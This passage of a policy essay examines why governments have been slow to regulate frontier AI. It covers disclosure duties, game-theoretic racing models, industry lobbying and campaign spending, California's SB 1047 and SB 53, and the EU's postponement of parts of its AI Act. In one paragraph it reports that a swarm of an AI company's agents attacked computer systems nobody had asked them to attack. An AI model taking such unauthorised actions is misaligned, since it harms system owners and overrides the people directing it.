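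Casper and colleagues also point out that a company may have reasons not to write down its worries. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a possible defect can be shown to a jury, and internal documents counted against Ford in a famous case it lost over its Pinto car. If the law requires a risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by not having one. Casper and colleagues expect such a requirement to encourage better safety work, especially if courts can compare developers' records.

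This reply seems right about the evidence that companies hold. A government can require companies to disclose existing facts without first knowing how dangerous a model is. Disclosure can do less about the immature science. A company that is obliged to evaluate a model must use the tests available, and if the result is clean, the regulator still can't be sure the model is safe. Disclosure could also make the staff shortage worse, since regulators would need people to read the reports.

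Required documents can be poor evidence too. A review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR's criticisms included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey on how useful the models were. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it hadn't published. METR could criticise the argument only because Anthropic had written it down and let outsiders examine it, so the case gives some support to Casper and colleagues, though a sceptic could also take it to show that risk reports are just paperwork.

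Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues accept that they can burden developers, though usually far less than substantive rules do. Disclosure also creates a security risk. Casper and colleagues ask developers to describe their security only in general terms, but they want the authorities to receive the documents unredacted. A full record of a model's dangerous abilities would attract thieves, and a small agency might not protect it well. Companies also worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only if the information persuaded lawmakers to act, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

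### Do better-informed governments act sooner?

So far, governments that know less about frontier AI have passed rules earlier than those that know more, the opposite of what should happen if ignorance is the main obstacle. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has tested frontier models ever since, but it has no frontier AI law. The EU agreed its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, before the AI Office existed. California legislated without a comparable institute of its own.

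Comparing a handful of governments can't settle the question, and they differ in many other ways. Following a single government over time gives the view more support. China issued rules on synthetic content on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. Neuillé argues that ChatGPT quickly made them inadequate. Chinese regulators wrote the Interim Measures after they had seen what people did with chatbots. This fits the view that governments act when they learn something. It also suggests that a rule written too early needn't do lasting damage if the government is willing to write another.

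Britain is the hardest case for the account to explain. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues thought a British draft law might be only a few months away, but Britain still had no frontier AI law by December 2026. The government had warnings from its own experts. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, states that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It also says that AISI wants to work with developers on technical standards and isn't seeking to mandate requirements for them.

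AISI is part of a government department, and making law isn't its job. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. AISI can test models before release because companies let it. If it publicly pressed for binding duties, it might lose some of their goodwill, though it would no longer need that goodwill if companies had a binding duty to provide access.

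## The view that no government wants to move first

On this view, Britain's ministers could believe every warning from their experts and still decline to legislate, because a government that regulates alone may lose companies and investment to countries without rules. Its armed forces may also have worse systems than a rival's. Each government therefore waits for the others, even if they would all prefer a world with rules.

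### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to regulate their frontier developers. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the country that gets it.

| | B regulates | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A abstains** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Country A doesn't know what B will do, so it considers both cases. If B regulates, A gets 3 by regulating too and 4 by abstaining, because A's companies can take business from B's. If B abstains, A gets 1 by regulating and 2 by abstaining. A does better by abstaining either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both abstain and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both regulated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a country that fully trusts the other to regulate still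 gains by abstaining.

The outcome changes if a lone regulator gets 2.5 instead of 1, perhaps because foreign companies follow its rules to keep selling to its customers, and a country that abstains while the other regulates gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because its untested models do damage at home. If B regulates, A gets 3 by regulating and 2.5 by abstaining. If B abstains, A gets 2.5 by regulating and 2 by abstaining. The same is true for B, so both countries regulate even without a treaty or trust in each other.

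Changing only one payoff isn't enough. If only the abstainer's payoff falls to 2.5, each country wants to do whatever the other does, and A should regulate only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to regulate. If only the lone regulator's payoff rises to 2.5, each country wants to do the opposite, so one regulates and the other benefits without regulating.

The dispute is therefore about the size of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they have the payoffs wrong. It argues that racing makes accidents more likely and encourages rivals to race too, and that the winner may gain less than supporters expect, so the 4 in the table is too high.

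### Formal models of racing

The best-known formal model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

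The model also includes enmity between teams, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose full safety, its rival could cut its own safety to 0.6 and win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the rival could overtake it only by abandoning precautions completely. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the rival minds losing less, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two hostile teams that are exactly level take no precautions.

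*Racing to the precipice* also finds that adding more teams can make a race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so openness alone may not make a race safer.

In this model a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that restriction in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They study two countries that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work. They assume that pausing is perfectly safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be any size.

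A simplified case shows why C matters. Suppose a country would certainly lose if both paused and certainly win if it alone raced, and the loser gets nothing. Pausing gives it 0 and racing gives it 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C, so it prefers to pause once C is above about 5.7. If the loser still gets 0.3, because some of the winner's benefits spread, that threshold falls to about 3.7. A government that expects to share in a rival's success would therefore prefer to pause at a lower C.

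Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level. They accept that there is currently limited room for a pause, but they cite polls and expert statements as signs that people now take loss of control more seriously. Their thresholds are rough, since the 15% rests on surveys of researchers' opinions. (Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

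*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be. The table shows one way this can happen. Suppose that if either country abstains, both face a risk of disaster that lowers each one's expected payoff by 5. If B abstains, A gets 1 − 5 = −4 by regulating and 2 − 5 = −3 by abstaining. A faces the same danger either way, so it still abstains, and a larger disaster wouldn't change that choice. But if B regulates, A gets 3 by regulating and 4 − 5 = −1 by abstaining, so it regulates.

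A large shared danger can make governments want to regulate together without giving any of them a reason to go first. This holds only if one country's models alone could cause the whole disaster. If a country's own models add to the danger, it makes itself somewhat safer by regulating alone.

### What governments have said

American officials make the argument most openly. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a *New York Times* report, notes that President Trump has said regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China. The newspaper interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, and found that many countries were waiting for the United States and China to lead.

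European leaders worry about having no AI industry to regulate. In 2025 French President Emmanuel Macron warned, in Parekh's paraphrase, that if the United States and China keep all the leading AI companies, Europe may have the best regulations in the world but will not be regulating anything. In September 2026 the EU's commissioners were asking whether tougher rules would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if nobody else followed, and they had not reached a conclusion by the end of the month.

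Macron's remark combines two worries. One is that strict rules will stop European companies from catching up, which would reduce what a government gains by regulating alone. The other is that Europe has few leading developers, which would be true under any rules. That shortage is a reason for Europe to invest in AI, but not evidence that regulation caused it.

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill to do this because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 it reported a further delay of at least a year while ministers planned a broader bill. The government's latest official position, in December 2026, was still its October promise to consider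 using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The British case is good evidence for this view, except that ministers apparently feared regulating without the United States rather than regulating first. The EU had already passed its act when they put off their bill. If other governments think the same way, a new EU or Californian law will do little to reassure them, but a US federal law could matter a great deal.

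### The same problem among companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make them safer.

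He had rejected the same idea in 2023, when he thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. His new plan would not stop training. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
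3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei took the first step alone because it doesn't require Anthropic to fall behind. The second limits speed, so he wants the companies to take it together.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

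In this model, companies go fast mainly because they are competing for first place. Without that competition, a company going at the racing pace would accept another month of delay in return for less than a tenth of the safety that the month would bring. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, though foreign rivals could also read the findings.

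Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard, only how much they would lose by doing so if its assumptions were right.

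Amodei's second step also has a legal problem. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and it might forbid an agreement to improve products more slowly. Amodei asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

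Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They say the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. Their complaint cites a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

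The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But the exemption is unpopular. Republican senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Because it is ahead, Anthropic could benefit if every company slowed down.

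These are good reasons not to leave the terms to the companies, and the government could set them instead. A national law that limited every American developer equally would solve the problem among those developers without a private agreement. Governments have no authority above them that could do the same, and treaties need their consent. A government that says foreign competition prevents it from acting may therefore be right about a costly limit on the speed of development, but competition between its own companies is a reason for it to act.

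Foreign competition also limits which restrictions Amodei will accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On the same day, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). One company can evidently pause releases without waiting for its competitors, but doing so doesn't by itself slow research, which is where the race takes place in Gan's model.

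### When the race is an excuse

Some critics think that governments use the race to justify a choice they have made for other reasons. One way to test this is to ask whether a government would welcome rules that also bound its rivals. In the table, both countries prefer 3 to 2, so a government in a real prisoner's dilemma would want a common limit and regret that it can't get one.

Trump gives different reasons for opposing AI rules. According to Parekh, he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and he has called AI's safety risks a hoax. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Someone who believes the danger is a hoax would probably oppose the rules even if China adopted them too, in which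 case competition with China isn't the obstacle.

Some evidence does support the view that no government wants to move first. Trump may reject a common limit because he expects China to cheat, and the White House did agree to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a serious case for worrying about cheating. It finds that an agreement between two countries holds only while each has time to respond to the other's secret progress. But this is a reason to improve monitoring and respond faster, and it doesn't explain calling the risk a hoax.

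The claim that a Chinese lead would be disastrous also needs more support than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Without answers, nobody can say whether a rule that delayed American companies by two weeks would matter.

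Many rules would put a country at little disadvantage. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire argues that the United States should regulate safety at home and also maximise its lead over China. These goals sometimes conflict, but requiring developers to protect model weights from theft would serve both. Congress hasn't passed even that requirement, and fear of falling behind China doesn't easily explain why.

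Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from the same problem as Amodei, that each company or country can slow itself but not the others. They propose a first step that slows nobody down. A company would publish who has the power to stop a system, what would make them use that power, and how long it takes to build a model and to check it. Publishing this would cost some money and invite scrutiny but wouldn't reveal technical secrets. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Their list probably leaves out many first steps that nobody copied, so it shows that going first can work but not how often it does.

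What a government gains or loses by regulating alone thus depends on the rule, and existing laws fit this pattern. The EU and California both acted without waiting for the US federal government or China, although California had more to lose than most because several leading developers are based there. Their laws rely mainly on assessment and disclosure. Neither limits how fast a developer may improve its models, the kind of rule a government would have most reason to fear adopting alone.

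## The view that companies and their political allies have blocked rules

Critics of the AI industry think the existing laws are mild because companies with something to lose defeated, weakened or postponed stronger rules, with help from friendly politicians. In their view, legislators had those rules ready in time.

The usual name for this is regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect what the state does. Capture in this broad sense is very common, because almost every law annoys somebody who then complains to a legislator. The critics make a stronger claim, that governments would have passed stricter or earlier rules if companies had not got involved.

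It is hard to prove that companies have blocked rules, because a company and an official may already agree. For example, if President Trump would call AI's safety risks a hoax even without industry lobbying, the lobbying has not changed his position. Better evidence would be an official who changed position after meeting companies, or a bill whose wording changed in the way they had asked.

### How companies influence rules

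In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study based on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen of the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic researchers, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Because the study records what experts believed about the industry, it can't establish how many rules the industry changed.

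Lobbying works partly because the costs of a rule fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread across many people. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $20 million each and be worth $2 to each of 100 million people. Its benefits are twice its costs, so a legislature should pass it. But each developer has good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting it, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $2. The developers' lobbyists will also read every draft of the bill, while few members of the public will.

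Companies also supply expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those who know more, which in AI mostly means the dominant technology companies. Their advice can affect the result even when it is sincere. An official who asks a developer whether outside audits are practical may be asking someone whose job the audits would make harder. Governments with few technical staff of their own have little to compare the answer with.

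The same expertise can improve a law, though. Brookings describes a flaw in a May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, under which a developer would have stayed liable for its model even if another developer altered it indefinitely. Legislators need to hear about mistakes like this, and the companies that would have to follow the law are likely to notice them first.

Companies can also offer voluntary commitments in place of law, and legislators may see little point in requiring what companies already do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 1047 that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the state could enforce those procedures.

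Companies can withdraw voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework to remove its unilateral commitments to pause development. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right, but a company under a legal duty would have had to persuade a legislature to change the law first. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies' own safety practices, including evaluations, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

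### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign money is the most visible channel of influence. In the United States, most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI in the 2026 midterms.

The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Anthropic is a major backer of a rival network, Public First, which argues for stricter safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), published two days after the vote, reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68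 House and Senate seats.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups that favour stricter rules had outspent those that favour lighter ones, by nearly $28 million to $22 million. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, including $20 million announced in February, according to WYSU (2026). According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the donations on elections.

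The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a well-known author of AI rules without electing an opponent of them. (One can't even be sure that the money defeated him, since his side had nearly twice as much.)

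After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He links the retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

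A super PAC can report an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups modelled themselves on. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The overall win rate of 91% is therefore very weak evidence of what the money achieved.

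A member of Congress who sees a group spend $8 million against one state legislator may quietly decide not to sponsor an AI bill. This deterrent effect worries critics most, and election results would not show it either. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from this kind of fear. It leaves almost no record, so nobody knows how many bills it has prevented.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, eleven months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and two months after the *Guardian* reported a further delay to Britain's bill, so its spending can't explain the veto or the delay. Newsom signed SB 53 the month after the launch, and Governor Hochul approved New York's law before the end of the year.

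### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed it in September. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition.

Industry helped to change the bill before the veto. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* shows that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed a proposed state regulator called the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates in August 2024. Many of that month's changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to a TechCrunch report cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Wiener didn't accept all of the company's suggestions, but on 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the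 amended bill was probably feasible for companies like itself. This is fairly good evidence of influence, because Anthropic made specific requests and the text changed soon afterwards.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill are less clear. Besides asking for empirical evidence, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. That objection is hard to reconcile with his later signing of SB 53, which also covers only very large models. His request for evidence is more consistent with SB 53, which relies on disclosure. He may sincerely have wanted a lighter law, as the companies did.

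He may also have worried about the state's economy. The Little Hoover Commission, a California watchdog, reported that AI could add more than $400 billion to it by 2030. The lobbyists' best argument may be that developers will leave the state, and a governor who fears this behaves much like one who has given in to lobbying. This makes it difficult to separate the influence of companies from the race between governments in this case.

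False claims also filled much of the debate over SB 1047, according to Brookings. The Assembly committee felt it had to explain that downloaded copies of open models would not contain a permanent kill switch. Anyone who opposed the bill because of such a claim had been misled, rather than simply agreeing with the industry. But nobody has shown that false claims changed Newsom's mind.

The replacement was much weaker. These are the main differences, drawn from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the San Francisco Public Press:

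| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training begins | Large developers publish and follow their own framework |
| Safeguards | Developers must put reasonable safeguards in place | Developers describe what they do |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | No requirement |
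| Unredacted safety plans | Attorney General can see them | No right to see them |

SB 53 also lost provisions of its own on the way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts in an analysis dated 11 September:

- Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
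- They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They let companies keep their risk assessments of internal use out of public reports and send confidential summaries to the state.

Another late change narrowed the duty to report stolen or altered model weights to cases in which somebody dies or is injured. A company that discovers that a thief has copied its best model, but hasn't yet used it, doesn't have to report the theft under this provision. (One amendment did make the bill stricter, by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.)

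The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is more direct evidence of influence than anything known about the veto. The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies. Three other business groups said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

It remains unclear who asked for which change. Wiener's office said the governor's staff, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions, but a spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the office was unable to say who had made the individual edits.

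The veto probably delayed California's rules by about a year. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, so SB 1047 would probably have begun to bind companies in January 2025, 14 months after the Bletchley Declaration. SB 53 took effect 26 months after the declaration. If lobbying caused the veto, it also caused this delay and the loss of the audits. That effect is substantial, but much smaller than the gap between California and governments that have no frontier AI law.

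### Europe's postponement

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products as a safety component moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

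The European Commission's two main reasons were competitiveness and the late technical standards, which meant companies would have had to comply before they knew what compliance involved. Supporters of the package spoke of "simplification" and "burden reduction". Most member states supported adjusting the timetable. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry.

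Critics saw the delay as a concession to business. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that big technology companies had lobbied for more time and simpler rules, and that the regulation "delivered for the business lobby". Some civil society organisations called it a retreat from hard-won rights.

Both explanations may be true, because the late standards are a real problem and also a convenient reason for delay. The Commission originally proposed to apply the rules once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final regulation fixes those dates, so everyone knows when the duties begin, but companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. Raposo disagrees with the critics because she thinks the act regulates too much, but she also finds the changes "more cosmetic than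 real" and says that Brussels has only gained time.

The Omnibus is weaker evidence that companies have blocked rules on frontier models. The EU did not postpone the duties on developers of these models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on schedule. Haynes adds that the package gave the Commission and its AI Office more responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. If frontier developers had controlled the process, they would presumably have first delayed the rules aimed at them. The pressure for delay came from a much wider group of businesses, including manufacturers that use AI in their products.

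An earlier attempt to weaken the EU's rules on frontier models had failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the makers of these models with codes of conduct. France and Germany both had young AI companies that they hoped would catch up with the American leaders. The EU still agreed on binding duties the following month.

### Companies that ask for regulation

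Not every company has tried to stop regulation. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 when no other large developer did. OpenAI took a more limited position, asking Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules.

A common suspicion is that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator for AI and treats regulatory capture as a serious danger, but it argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. SB 53 would be a poor barrier in any case because it puts little burden on start-ups. According to the San Francisco Public Press, only five companies were large enough to fall under it when Newsom signed it.

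A company might also ask for a weak rule to prevent a strong one. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder.

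Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California's law and wanted any override of state laws to be narrow. He agreed that the draft needed improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his reply and rejects most of it. Mowshowitz argues that the government must be able to block a model first and go to court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible.

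Cimino's defence of the threshold is also weaker than it sounds, because California and the federal draft use it for different purposes. California uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to help decide which risks a developer has to assess and write about, and they are workable for that modest disclosure duty. Under the federal draft, officials would have to show that harm on that scale was imminent before they could stop a release, which could make this emergency power very difficult to use.

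On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organiser, the Center for AI Safety, also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

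The signatories probably don't all mean the same thing by "self-serving". Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who argued for more disclosure rules in their paper on evidence-based policy, all signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. People who want stricter rules may object that Anthropic asks for too little, while Verdon's allies are more likely to object that it asks for rules at all.

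Anthropic's record supports some of the criticism. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that the company opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53, but omits its August 2024 letter, which was cautiously favourable to SB 1047, though only after the bill was amended. Amodei answered similar criticism in October, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor". Outsiders can't check this as long as Wiener's office won't say who asked for the cuts. A legislature could easily settle such disputes by publishing who requested each amendment.

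## The view that waiting is justified

Some people think governments have been right to hold back, regardless of what the companies wanted. President Trump and his officials mostly say that existing law is enough for now and that new rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. Several academics take the dangers more seriously but think restricting the models is the wrong response.

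Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, separates two things that people call regulating AI. One is regulating its use in areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks this is feasible and already happening. He notes that state legislators had introduced some 370 AI-related measures in 2026 by the time he wrote in June, though these weren't all about frontier models. The other is limiting the development of more capable models, where he sees three obstacles:

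- Inspectors have little to look for. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and uranium, but from the outside, training a dangerous model looks like ordinary computing.
- Countries keep agreements that cost them little and abandon expensive ones, as they have with promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. AI also brings military advantages, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger.
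- Limits would be hard to sustain politically. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without their citizens noticing, while limits on AI might mean slower drug development and worse weather forecasts.

Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar position for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies need time to build products and reorganise work around them. They argue that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

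Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can misuse a model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They propose dealing with misuse by making society harder to damage.

### Existing law

On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued for waiting. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said that it was not the time for new laws, but that the time might come once product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient. He also rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses the company behind it, saying that if a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

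Ferguson's own agency is now testing this. The FTC opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026, and on 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands are meant to collect evidence for a possible lawsuit and are not accusations of lawbreaking, but they show that a government can put pressure on frontier developers without a new statute.

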